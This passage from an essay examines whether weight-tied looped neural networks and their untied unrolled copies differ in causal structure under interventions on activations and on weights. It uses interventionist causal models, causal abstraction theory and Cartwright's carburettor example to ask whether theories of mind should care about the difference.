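# Weight-tied loops and untied unrolled copies under intervention: do they differ in causal structure, and should theories of mind care?

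## Tied networks, untied copies and what an intervention is

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes on the results. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they change from input to input. In a language model, the input is text in numerical form and the output is a set of probabilities for the next word or part of a word. Engineers also call stored values "parameters", a broader term that here means the same as "weights".

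Most networks give every layer its own weights. A tied network, or loop, applies a single layer or a block of layers several times over, feeding the output of the block back in as its next input. Each pass is an iteration. Let h_t be the activations after iteration t, let w be all the weights of the block taken together, and let f be the calculation that the block performs. A loop of T iterations then follows the rule

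h_t = f(h_(t−1); w), for t = 1, …, T.

An engineer can also write the same calculation out as a stack of T separate blocks, each with its own stored weights, and start all of them at the loop's values. This is the untied copy:

h_t = f(h_(t−1); w_t), with every w_t equal to w.

If both networks start from the same activations h_0, they agree on h_1, because w_1 and w are the same numbers. They therefore agree on h_2 and on every later activation up to h_T. They differ in storage, since for a block with N weights the loop stores N values and the copy stores N times T.

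Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes explainers on language-model design, describes a model that runs its 22 blocks twice, which makes 44 block applications when unrolled. Application 23 reuses the weights of block 1, and application 24 those of block 2. The activations differ between passes because block 1 receives different inputs the second time. The model therefore has to store separate intermediate results for each pass, the same number as a stack of 44 distinct blocks would need, so looping reduces only the number of weights.

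Some working language models use weight-tied loops. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that loops a core of four layers and has an effective depth of 132 layers at 32 iterations. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ouro family, whose 2.6-billion-parameter version runs a stack of 48 layers four times.

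The update rule is slightly more complicated in real models. Huginn's core receives the original input at every iteration and starts from a random state, so a faithful copy needs the same input at every block and the same random start. Ouro has a gate that can end the loop early, but an untied copy has a fixed number of blocks, so the two can be compared only for a fixed number of iterations. Both models tie weights only between iterations, so the 48 layers within Ouro's stack all have different weights.

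### A copy is not a rival network

Machine-learning researchers often compare looped and untied networks, but they usually train the two separately, so the networks end up with different weights and compute different things. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Inside the Loop*. In their task, a network receives the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order and has to find the node a given number of hops from a starting node. They trained a four-layer loop with eight iterations and an untied network of 32 layers, which has the same effective depth and about eight times the parameters (25.72 million against 3.22 million). At the learning rate that suited the loop, the loop solved the task in all five training runs and the untied network in none. At a lower rate, the untied network succeeded in four runs out of five.

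Even then, the two networks did not solve the task the same way. Sesodia and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the intermediate nodes from the activations. For a four-hop question, the nodes along the path became readable in the loop one after another, a few layers apart, and the answer was readable by layer 16. In the successful untied network, nothing past the starting node was readable for the first 25 layers, and then the remaining nodes all became readable between layers 26 and 30.

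None of this bears on the untied copy. If the experimenters had unrolled their trained loop into 32 layers and copied the weights across, along with the small, untied learned vector that this loop adds at each iteration, the copy would have shown the same gradual progress layer for layer. The contrast they found comes from the effect of training with tied weights. That is a good reason for engineers to care about loops, but it is not evidence about the causal structure of a loop and a copy whose weights are equal. Geiping and colleagues also trained a non-recurrent version of Huginn, but they matched it for parameter count, so it is even further from an unrolled copy.

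Zhu and colleagues describe one view of looped models, that they simply share parameters, which reduces the number of parameters without changing the computation. This view is right for any undisturbed run. What happens when someone disturbs a run is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some theory of causation.

### Setting a variable from outside

Interventionism ties causation to manipulation: roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the idea its best-known mathematical form. For Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), a causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, and each equation stands for a process that fixes the variable on the left from those on the right. A model of a medical treatment might read

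z = f_Z(u_Z)
x = f_X(z, u_X)
y = f_Y(x, u_Y)

where x is the treatment, y the patient's response, z something that influences how much treatment the patient gets, and the u terms are background factors that the model leaves unexplained. To represent an experimenter who gives everyone the dose x_0, Pearl deletes the middle equation, writes x = x_0 in its place and keeps the others. He writes this operation do(x_0). It presupposes that one equation can change while the rest stay as they are, a condition known as modularity, which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright disputes with the example of a carburettor.

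Setting a variable is different from observing it. Low atmospheric pressure causes storms and also moves a barometer's needle, so the needle predicts storms, but pushing the needle by hand does not change the weather.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* has an example that comes very close to the problem of loops and copies. Take the system

Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V

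and substitute the first line into the second. The result is Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The pair of equations with this new line has exactly the same solutions as the original pair, and no amount of passive observation of X, Y and Z could tell them apart. Yet they are different causal models. Put in some numbers: a = 2, b = 1, c = 3, no background disturbance, and X = 1. Both models give Y = 2 and Z = 7. Now set Y to 5 from outside. In the original model Z rises to 16; in the rewritten one it stays at 7, because there Y has no influence on Z. On an interventionist view the correct model is the one that gets this right. Two systems can therefore agree in everything they do when left alone and still differ in causal structure.

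Not every way of changing X counts as a test of what X causes. The philosopher James Woodward worked out the requirements in *Making Things Happen* (Woodward (2003)), and Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, restates them compactly. An ideal intervention I on X, with respect to an effect Y, meets these conditions:

1. I causes X and cuts X off from all its other causes.
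2. I does not cause Y by any path that bypasses X.
3. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a path bypassing X.

Hoffmann-Kolss (2023), in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, illustrates the last two with a researcher testing whether a painkiller relieves a headache. If the researcher gives the patient the pill with a glass of water, the water may relieve the headache, since mild dehydration can cause headaches. Giving the pill with water can then affect the headache by a route that bypasses the pill. If the patient has had too much sun and the researcher calls her into a cool room to take the pill, the treatment coincides with another cause of relief.

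Under these rules, X is causally relevant to Y if at least one intervention on X would change Y while variables off the path between them are held fixed. If one intervention leaves Y unchanged, X may still be relevant, since a different change to X might change Y. The intervention also doesn't have to be one that anyone could carry out. Dong cites Woodward's example of moving the Moon to twice its present distance. Perhaps no physically possible process could do this without disturbing something else, but we can still use Newtonian mechanics to calculate the effect on the tides.

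In a loop, altering the weight w to test whether the activation h_1 influences h_3 violates condition 2, the one about bypass routes. The new weight changes h_1, but it also acts directly at iterations 2 and 3, so it affects h_3 by routes that bypass h_1. In the untied copy, altering w_1 affects h_3 only through h_1, so condition 2 holds. Condition 1 still fails, because h_1 continues to depend on h_0 through the altered weight. Overwriting h_1 itself avoids both problems in either network.

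Weight changes are interventions on weights. If w is treated as a variable, every effect of changing it trivially runs through w. In Pearl's equations above, however, quantities like w are part of the functions f and are not listed as variables. To intervene on one, a modeller has to add it to the causal graph as what is sometimes called a mechanism node, a variable that stands for a parameter or a law rather than an activation.

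### What would happen if

A claim of the form "if X were set to x, Y would be y" is an interventionist counterfactual. We evaluate it by replacing the equation for X with X = x, solving the modified model, and checking whether Y = y. The philosopher David Lewis had earlier evaluated counterfactuals differently, by what holds in the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extended the causal-model method from simple antecedents to logically complex ones and found that the extended method violates modus ponens, the basic rule that lets us infer B from "if A then B" and A.

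A two-iteration loop shows how. Suppose each iteration doubles its input, with h_1 = 2 and h_2 = 4. The sentence "if h_2 were set to 4, then if h_1 were set to 5, h_2 would be 4" is true, because setting h_2 from outside removes its dependence on h_1. Since h_2 is in fact 4, modus ponens would then give "if h_1 were set to 5, h_2 would be 4", which is false because h_2 would be 10. Fixing a variable at the value it already has leaves every number in the run unchanged but changes which further counterfactuals are true.

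Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, replies to the counterexample, and *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* explores a replacement for Lewis's reading that would fit the causal models better. The dispute concerns conditionals nested inside conditionals. As Briggs notes, modus ponens still holds when the consequent is not itself a conditional. Most questions about a network have that simpler form.

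### An activation, a physical part, a stored weight

"Intervening on a network" can mean quite different operations, and the loop and its untied copy respond differently to some of them.

The mildest intervention is a momentary change to an activation. An experimenter stops the run after iteration t, overwrites some or all of h_t and lets the remaining iterations finish. Sesodia and colleagues did this to their loop, replacing activations from one prompt with those from another that used the same ring but a different starting node. The loop and the untied copy must give identical results under this kind of intervention, because every later step applies the same f with the same weight values. Storing those values in one place in memory or several doesn't change the arithmetic.

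A lasting clamp or lesion disables a physical unit, or holds it at one value, for the whole run. Whether it affects the loop and the untied copy differently depends primarily on the hardware, and the update rules alone do not settle it. Suppose one chip has a single physical block of circuitry whose outputs run back to its inputs, and another has T such blocks in a row. Burning out one unit would affect every iteration on the looped chip but only one layer on the other. Ordinary graphics processors run all the layers of any network on the same shared circuits, so a broken multiplier could corrupt many layers of both the loop and the copy. A programmer who clamps in software, by holding unit 7 of the block at zero on every iteration, is in effect making T activation interventions in a single run, and can make the same T interventions on the copy.

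The last operation, a parameter intervention, changes a stored weight. Replacing w with w′ in the loop changes every iteration, whereas replacing w_2 in the copy changes only the second block. An engineer can make the copy do whatever the edited loop does by changing all T of its stored values to w′. No edit to the loop's weight can change the second iteration alone, because the loop has no separate w_2. Giving that iteration its own stored value would make the network partly untied.

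A system's intervention profile is the full list of what would follow from each intervention it allows. The loop and the untied copy have the same profile for activations but different profiles for weights. In a graph of the activations alone, both networks are the same chain from h_0 to h_T, with the same function at every link. If we add mechanism nodes, the graphs differ, because the loop has one node w with an arrow to every iteration, while the copy has T nodes with one arrow each. One could count this as a difference in causal structure, or reply that the mechanism nodes merely record how an engineer chose to store some constants. The formalism does not settle which view is right. As Dong points out, causal models define effects relative to variables that somebody has already chosen, and the standard framework has no procedure for checking that choice.

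The other part of the question is whether a theory of mind has any reason to care whether the weights are tied. On causal structure theories of consciousness, how a system's parts affect one another matters, not only which outputs follow from which inputs. If the relevant parts are activations, such a theory has to treat the loop and its untied copy alike. If they include stored weights, or the physical units that do the computing, it may have to treat the two differently, even though their activations are the same in every undisturbed run.

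## A three-step loop and its untied copy, worked through

A network with one activation and one weight is small enough to check by hand. Let the loop follow the rule

x_t = w·x_(t−1) + 1

with w = 0.5, a starting value x_0 = 4 and three iterations. The first iteration gives 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, the second gives 2.5 and the third gives 2.25. The untied copy takes the same three steps with three stored weights, w_1, w_2 and w_3. All of them start at 0.5, so the copy also produces 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Real networks apply a nonlinear function at each step, which this rule leaves out. Adding one would change the numbers, but each weight would still act at the same iterations.

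If we set x_2 to 5 from outside, the last iteration multiplies 5 by 0.5 and adds 1, so x_3 = 3.5 in both networks. x_1 stays at 3, since no later step feeds back into it. Setting x_1 to 5 instead gives x_2 = 3.5 and x_3 = 2.75, again in both. The two networks match in this way for any activation intervention and any starting value.

### Raising the weight

Raising the loop's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 changes all three iterations, which now give 3.4, 3.04 and 2.824. The output rises by 0.574. In the copy, an engineer can raise any one of the weights, any two or all three.

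| Copy's weights raised to 0.6 | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | Change in x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| w_1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.35 | 0.10 |
| w_2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| w_3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| w_1 and w_2 | 3.4 | 3.04 | 2.52 | 0.27 |
| w_1 and w_3 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.62 | 0.37 |
| w_2 and w_3 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.68 | 0.43 |
| all three | 3.4 | 3.04 | 2.824 | 0.574 |

The three single changes add 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 to the output, which makes 0.50, whereas the tied change adds 0.574. The missing 0.074 comes from interaction between the iterations. Written out in full, the copy's output is

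x_3 = 4·w_1·w_2·w_3 + w_2·w_3 + w_3 + 1.

Because the weights multiply one another, the effect of raising one depends on the values of the others. Raising w_3 by 0.1 adds a tenth of x_2 to x_3, which is 0.25 if x_2 is still 2.5, but 0.304 if the first two weights have already gone up and x_2 is 3.04. Raising w_1 and w_2 together adds 0.02 beyond their separate effects. Raising w_1 and w_3 together also adds 0.02, and raising w_2 and w_3 together adds 0.03. Raising all three adds another 0.004 beyond the separate and pairwise effects.

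Tying plays no part in this interaction, since the copy, shown in the bottom row of the table, matches the loop exactly. In both networks, the third iteration's share of the 0.574 depends on which weights were raised first, and is either 0.25 or 0.304. The interaction shrinks quickly as the change gets smaller. For a rise of 0.01, the separate effects sum to 0.05 and the joint effect is 0.0507, which is why training by gradients can add the separate effects.

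The loop can reach only the first and last of the eight rows, because it uses the same weight at every step, while the copy's three weights can be set independently. The loop's parameter interventions are therefore the equal-weight subset of the copy's. For example, no value of w reproduces the row for w_2, where x_1 is 3 and x_2 is 2.8. In the loop x_1 = 4w + 1, so x_1 is 3 only if w is 0.5, which makes x_2 2.5.

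Someone who saw only the output could miss this. Setting the loop's weight to about 0.529 gives an output of 2.4, the same as raising w_2 alone in the copy. But x_1 is then about 3.12 in the loop and 3 in the copy. The outputs also differ for other inputs. Starting from x_0 = 0, the copy gives 1.8 and the loop about 1.81.

### Weights as nodes in the graph

Both networks have the same chain, x_0 → x_1 → x_2 → x_3. When mechanism nodes are added, the loop's single W has arrows to x_1, x_2 and x_3, while the copy's W_1, W_2 and W_3 have one arrow each.

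An experimenter can test for these arrows, so they are more than a drawing convention. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that holds all but two variables constant, varies one of the two and draws an arrow if the other responds. In the loop, raising W to 0.6 while holding x_1 at 3 and x_2 at 2.5 moves the output from 2.25 to 2.5, so W has a direct arrow to x_3. In the copy, raising W_1 while holding x_1, x_2 and the other two weights constant leaves the output at 2.25, so W_1 has no direct arrow to x_3.

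Most of the literature on graphs of this kind is about games and artificial agents. The statistician Philip Dawid drew parameters as nodes in 2002 and called them parameter variables. Later "mechanised" causal models divide their variables into mechanism variables (the mechanism nodes) and object-level variables (the quantities the model is about).

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and one time in four it slips the other way. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9. The object-level variables are the mouse's choice, its position and its reward. The mechanism variables are its decision rule, the chance of slipping and the probability that the cheese is on the right. If an experimenter changes that probability so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this,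 its decision rule changes, so the graph has an arrow from the cheese probability to the decision rule. An object-level intervention, such as pushing the mouse to the left in one trial, does not change the decision rule.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, likewise treat fixing an object-level variable and fixing a mechanism variable as separate basic operations. In a network, the first is an activation intervention and the second a parameter intervention. If we look only at the activations, a parameter intervention is what this literature calls a soft intervention. It replaces the rule for x_2 with another, such as 0.6·x_1 + 1, so x_2 still depends on x_1. A hard intervention sets x_2 to a fixed number, so x_2 no longer depends on x_1.

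### One node or three for a tied weight

Mechanised models usually give every object-level variable its own mechanism node. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds one new parent for each variable, and the definition in *Discovering Agents* requires equal numbers of object-level and mechanism variables. The untied copy fits this rule, but the loop computes three activations with one stored weight, so a modeller must either break the rule or draw the tying some other way.

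One way to keep three nodes is to draw arrows from W_1 to W_2 and W_3, so that a change to W_1 spreads to the others. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between mechanisms, but Hammond and colleagues allow them only into agents' decision rules, which would rule these arrows out. The bigger problem is that the graph would falsely imply that someone could set W_2 alone to 0.6 in the loop and get 2.4. It would also treat the first iteration as the source of the weight, though nothing in the machine justifies this.

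If the arrows form a ring, in which W_2 copies W_1, W_3 copies W_2 and W_1 copies W_3, no weight is privileged, and setting any one of them to 0.6 sets all three to 0.6. But if nobody intervenes, any shared value satisfies the three equations, so the ring does not explain why the weight is 0.5. It also permits setting W_1 to 0.5 and W_2 to 0.6 at the same time, which the loop does not. A modeller could instead merge x_1, x_2 and x_3 into one three-part variable with one mechanism. That would satisfy the rule, but the graph would no longer show what happens when somebody sets x_2 alone.

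There is a good reason to break the rule and draw a single node for W. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) discuss two agents, one who wants more bicycles in the world and one who wants fewer. They argue that giving each agent's utility its own node would be a mistake, because the link between the two nodes would be logical, not causal. Drawing three nodes for the loop's weight would have the same defect. If W_1, W_2 and W_3 are three names for one location in memory, they are equal because they are the same thing, not because a process keeps them equal. Cartwright's carburettor example raises the same question of whether laws that cannot change separately should count as one mechanism or several.

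Game theory already has a model with one mechanism node and two children. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an absent-minded driver who passes two exits on a highway. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both. The driver cannot tell the junctions apart and so has to follow the same decision rule at both, which the paper represents as a single rule node with an arrow to each decision. With a separate rule for each junction, the driver could go straight on at the first, exit at the second and get 4. With a shared rule of driving on with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is at most 4/3. The driver is limited to settings in which both rules are equal, just as the loop is limited to settings in which every step has the same weights.

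Fox and colleagues also compare two versions of a coin game. In one, a player has forgotten the outcome of an earlier decision but has a separate rule for each decision. In the other, the player doesn't know whether there was an earlier decision and has one rule for both. The two versions have identical object-level graphs and differ only when the graphs include mechanisms. The loop and the copy differ in the same way, except that the player makes an independent random draw from the shared rule at each decision, while the loop involves no chance.

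### A master store

A third design falls between the loop and the copy. It has three stores, one for each iteration, and a master store whose value the machine copies into all three between runs. If an engineer raises the master to 0.6, the refresh carries the new value to every iteration and the next output is 2.824, as in the loop. If the engineer instead raises only the second store to 0.6, after the refresh, the next output is 2.4, as in the copy. The next refresh restores the second store to 0.5, and the following run gives 2.25.

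In the graph, a master node M has arrows to W_1, W_2 and W_3, each of which has an arrow to its own activation. Setting W_2 to 0.6 with Pearl's do-operation cuts the arrow from M, so no refresh can undo the change. An engineer who overwrites the second store, however, leaves the copying process intact. To represent this, the graph needs a separate node for that store in each run. Overwriting fixes the node for the present run, but the node for the next run still depends on M.

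How often the machine refreshes also matters. If it refreshes before every iteration, an edit to a store has an effect only when it falls between the refresh and the use. An engineer who raises the master after the first iteration then gets 3, 2.8 and 2.68, which is the table's row for w_2 and w_3. The more often the machine refreshes, the more it resembles a loop, with no obvious point at which it becomes one. Ordinary processors work somewhat like this, copying a weight from main memory into a small, fast memory before using it, so a loop running on real hardware has temporary copies too.

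Decision theorists face the same ambiguity in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents running the same program each choose whether to cooperate. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) distinguishes two ways of intervening on an agent's policy, which produce different causal graphs. One changes the compiled program inside a single agent and leaves its twin unchanged. On this reading, the shared source code is a common cause of both policies. The other changes how the source code compiles in every case, so it alters the twin as well. The source code corresponds to the master store and the compiled programs to the three local stores, so "changing the weight" is ambiguous in this design unless the store is specified. The phrase has only one meaning in a simple loop, which has a single store.

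### The same structure, relative to what?

Whether two systems have the same causal structure therefore depends on which variables and which interventions we have in mind. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, build this into the definition of a causal model, which for them consists of variables, equations and a set of allowed interventions. They call two models equivalent if the models have the same variables with the same possible values, allow the same interventions and agree on every statement about what would follow from setting some variables. (In models with chance, the statements must have the same probabilities.) Applied to networks, this gives the following definition:

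*Two systems have the same causal structure relative to a set of variables V and a set of interventions I if, for every starting input and every intervention in I, all the variables in V take the same values in both.*

If V is the set of activations and I is all ways of setting them, the loop and the copy have the same structure because their equations are identical. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) distinguishes observational equivalence, which requires two models to match without interventions, from interventional equivalence, which requires them to match under interventions as well, and from counterfactual equivalence, which is stricter still. As models of their activations, the loop and the copy are equivalent in all three senses.

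Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, gives a reason to doubt that the extra weight nodes in the copy's full graph count as a difference in themselves. When two models have different variables, Beckers compares them on the variables they share, with any other background factors held at a particular setting. A model in which C determines E directly is then equivalent, with regard to C and E, to one in which C determines D and D determines E. The number of arrows between C and E isn't essential, because a modeller can always find another intermediate variable to insert. By this standard, if we hold the weights at 0.5 and compare only activations, it makes no difference whether the graph has one weight node or three.

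The comparison becomes harder when we include the weights as variables, because the two networks then have different variables. The loop has W, and the copy has W_1, W_2 and W_3. To compare them, we need a way to translate one set into the other.

### Is the loop an exact transformation of the copy?

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, developed such a translation for systems that scientists describe at different levels of detail, such as a gas described by its molecules or by its temperature and pressure. A function τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one. A second function ω turns each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simpler one. The simpler model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if these conditions hold:

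1. Every allowed intervention on the simpler model is the translation of at least one intervention on the detailed model.
2. If one detailed intervention includes all the settings of another and adds more, its translation must include all the settings of the other's translation.
3. Intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the simpler model.

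Let the untied copy be the detailed model and the loop the simpler one. The map τ leaves the activations unchanged and replaces three equal weights with one weight of the same value. If the weights differ, τ can take their average.

Suppose first that the allowed interventions on the copy are any setting of the activations, any setting of the three weights to one shared value, and any combination of these. The loop is then an exact transformation of the copy. Setting W_1, W_2 and W_3 to 0.6 in the copy gives activations of 3.4, 3.04 and 2.824, and the corresponding intervention on the loop, setting W to 0.6, gives the same activations. Each activation intervention on the copy translates into the same intervention on the loop.

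If we also allow raising W_2 alone, setting it to 0.6 gives activations of 3, 2.8 and 2.4. No setting of W in the loop produces these activations, but leaving W at 0.5 and setting x_2 to 2.8 does. So perhaps ω could translate "set W_2 to 0.6" as "set x_2 to 2.8".

Condition 2 rules this out. Raising all three weights includes raising W_2, so its translation would have to include setting x_2 to 2.8, but raising all three makes x_2 equal to 3.04. Setting any other activation fails for the same reason, because the two runs differ at every activation. Raising W_2 alone gives 3, 2.8 and 2.4, while raising all three weights gives 3.4, 3.04 and 2.824. The translation of raising W_2 could therefore set only W, which we have already seen is not enough. So the loop is not an exact transformation of the copy once the allowed interventions include this single-weight change, and choosing something other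 than the average for unequal weights would not help.

The failed translation also depends on the starting value. From x_0 = 6, raising W_2 in the copy gives 4, 3.4 and 2.7, while setting x_2 to 2.8 in the loop gives 4, 2.8 and 2.4. Raising W_2 changes how x_2 depends on x_1, while setting x_2 removes that dependence. The original definitions of causal abstraction cover only interventions that fix variables at particular values. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) extends the theory to changes that preserve such a dependence.

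Rubenstein and colleagues open with a medical example of what goes wrong when a translation is not exact. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types with opposite effects on the heart, so diets that raised it equally could do harm or good depending on which type they raised. The copy's average weight has the same problem. Raising any one of the three weights to 0.6 brings the average to about 0.533, but the output is 2.35, 2.4 or 2.5 depending on which weight we raise. Raising the average weight therefore has a definite effect in the loop, where the average is just w, but not in the copy unless we specify how the individual weights change.

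The same paper also covers processes that, like this loop, apply one linear rule at every step. If such a process settles down, a model of its resting values is an exact transformation of the step-by-step model, provided that every intervention holds a variable at one value for all time. With unlimited iterations, the example settles at 2 when w is 0.5 and at 2.5 when w is 0.6. Raising a single early weight in an endless untied copy has no lasting effect, because later iterations bring the value back to 2. So if the resting value is the only variable, changing the tied weight has an effect but changing a single early weight does not.

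### How much the exact result proves

The equal-weight translation is weaker evidence than it seems that the loop and the copy have the same causal structure. The translation also works in reverse. If w becomes three equal weights and "set W to 0.6" becomes "set all three to 0.6", then the copy, limited to equal weights, is an exact transformation of the loop. Beckers and Halpern criticise the definition of exact transformation for allowing this. In one of their examples, a model in which X_1 causes X_2 permits interventions only on X_1. Another model has no causal link between X_1 and X_2, and permits only interventions that set both to the same value. Each model is a transformation of the other, even though only one of them has X_1 causing X_2, because none of the permitted interventions would reveal the difference.

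Beckers and Halpern therefore propose stricter standards. Under their definition of abstraction, the translation of states determines the translation of interventions, and every state of the simpler model must correspond to some state of the detailed one. The loop is an abstraction of the copy if the copy's weights begin equal and only change together. The copy is not an abstraction of the loop, since no state of the loop corresponds to weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. *Strong* abstraction also tests every intervention that has a translation, including those the modeller had not allowed. The loop fails this test because setting the copy's weights to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 would translate into setting W to a single number, and no single number gives the right activations.

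*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) warns that exact transformations mean little when a model allows few interventions. The loop allows many, since its weights can be set to any shared value and its activations to any values. It rules out only changes that make the weights unequal, but those are the changes in dispute. One reason to include them comes from *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), where the full set of do-interventions on a model is enough to identify the whole model. On that view, leaving out changes to single weights omits part of the copy's causal structure. Someone who thinks the loop and the copy have the same structure can answer that these changes belong to the copy's structure only if its weights count as variables.

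### Why the choice of variables decides the matter

People can agree on the arithmetic and the definition of sameness but still disagree about whether the loop and the copy share a causal structure, because they disagree about whether V includes the weights. If the weights are only constants in the laws that link activations, V leaves them out and the structures are the same. But if a stored weight is a part of the system, with causes and effects of its own, V includes it and the structures differ.

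Experiments can't settle this unless we first agree on what each action counts as. Suppose an engineer overwrites the loop's weight with 0.6 after the first iteration and restores 0.5 after the second. The activations are 3, 2.8 and 2.4, the same as if the engineer had raised w_2 to 0.6 in the copy. A defender of the single-W graph will say that this was not an intervention on W, because W is the weight for a whole run, and that the engineer temporarily built a different network. An opponent will say that the weight at each iteration was always a separate variable.

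Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that this kind of defence can make a causal model impossible to refute by experiment. In an invented dialogue, a researcher who believes that A causes B asks a colleague to intervene on B. When his action also changes A, she replies that he can't have intervened on B alone, and she accepts his action as the right intervention only once the result fits her prediction. Jørgensen et al. prove that under this policy, every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test. A rule that counts an action as an intervention on W only if it changes all three iterations would have the same effect.

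To avoid the circle, we have to specify the operation in advance, for example as writing a number to a particular memory address before the run starts. Under that rule, the loop has one weight variable and the copy has three. If the rule also allows writing between iterations, the loop has a weight variable for each iteration, and the two machines differ in how long a change lasts. An edit to the loop's store affects every later iteration until someone reverses it, while an edit to w_2 affects only the second iteration. Anyone whose theory of mind counts stored weights among its variables has to specify which of these operations matter to the theory, and whether a machine with a master store belongs with the loop, the copy or neither.

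## Cartwright's carburettor and causal laws that cannot be changed one at a time

In a loop, the equation for every iteration uses the same stored weight, so changing the weight in one equation changes it in all of them. Philosophers were arguing about machines with this feature more than twenty years ago, and one of their main examples was the carburettor, the part of an older petrol engine that mixes fuel with air. Modularity is the condition that each causal law can change while the others stay the same. In *Causation*, Cartwright uses the carburettor to argue that some causal systems do not meet this condition.

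### Four laws and one chamber

Cartwright takes the workings of the carburettor from David Macaulay's illustrated book *The Way Things Work*. The pistons suck air through a narrow passage, the venturi. The air there has a low pressure, which draws fuel out of a nozzle. Pressing the accelerator pedal opens a throttle valve, which speeds up the air and draws in more fuel. Cartwright writes the part of this that controls the amount of fuel in the chamber as four equations ("gas" means gasoline):

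1. gas in chamber = f(airflow; α) × pumped gas + α′ × gas leaving the emulsion tube
2. airflow = g(air pressure in chamber; β)
3. gas leaving the emulsion tube = h(gas in the tube, air pressure in chamber; γ)
4. air pressure in chamber = j(suction of the pistons, throttle setting; σ)

Each equation gives the causes of the quantity on its left. The five Greek letters are parameters that all depend on the geometry of the chamber. To change any one law, an engineer has to redesign the chamber, which changes the other laws too. Suppose someone widens the venturi to let more fuel through and make the car accelerate harder. The wider passage also changes the drop in air pressure, and therefore how much fuel the air draws from the nozzle, so the attempt will probably backfire.

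Engineers build carburettors this way on purpose. A separate mechanism for each causal link would waste space and materials, so they look for one shape that does several jobs. Cartwright contrasts this with a circuit diagram that Pearl had shown in a talk, where each input to each component could change separately. Looped networks save memory in much the same way as the carburettor saves metal, and the two match closely:

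| Carburettor | Three-step loop |
|---|---|
| airflow, air pressure, gas in the chamber and gas leaving the tube | activations x_1, x_2 and x_3 |
| piston suction, throttle setting and fuel supply | starting value x_0 |
| four laws | three update equations |
| α, α′, β, γ and σ | the 0.5 in each update equation |
| geometry of the chamber | stored weight w |
| redesigning the chamber | overwriting w |

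The loop is a stricter case than the carburettor. Each of Cartwright's parameters depends in its own way on the chamber's many dimensions, so changes to several dimensions can cancel out in one parameter while altering another. Suppose, for illustration, that β equals p + q and γ equals p + 2q, where p and q are two dimensions of the chamber. Increasing p by 2 and reducing q by 1 raises β by 1 and leaves γ unchanged. With enough dimensions to adjust, an engineer might be able to change any one of the four laws alone. Cartwright also lists the geometry as only one of the things that each parameter depends on. In the loop, the parameter in every equation is w itself, which depends on nothing else, so no combination of adjustments can change one equation alone.

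Some real loops are only partly weight-tied. In the network that Sesodia and colleagues trained, an engineer could change the causal law of iteration 2 alone by changing that iteration's untied vector.

### Counting mechanisms

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defended a close connection between causation and manipulation. Woodward later set out their view of modularity in *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*. Ideally, each equation in a causal model stands for a distinct mechanism, and two mechanisms are distinct if either could in principle be changed without changing the other. For example, moving the barometer's needle by hand does not change how air pressure produces storms, so the needle and the storms have separate mechanisms.

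If changing a mechanism means changing its weight, the loop has one mechanism and its untied copy has three. Woodward's discussion of mirror neurons supports this count. These brain cells are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal do the same. If each task also uses some cells of its own, damage to those cells disrupts one task and spares the other, so there are two mechanisms. But if both tasks used exactly the same cells, Woodward asks why we shouldn't say that one mechanism performs both. A fully tied loop likewise uses the same weights on every pass, so it looks like one mechanism that runs three times.

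Woodward's formal definition of modularity gives a different count. A system of equations is modular if it meets these conditions:

1. Each equation continues to hold under some range of interventions on the variables on its right-hand side.
2. For each equation, it is possible to intervene on the variable on the left in a way that disrupts only that equation.

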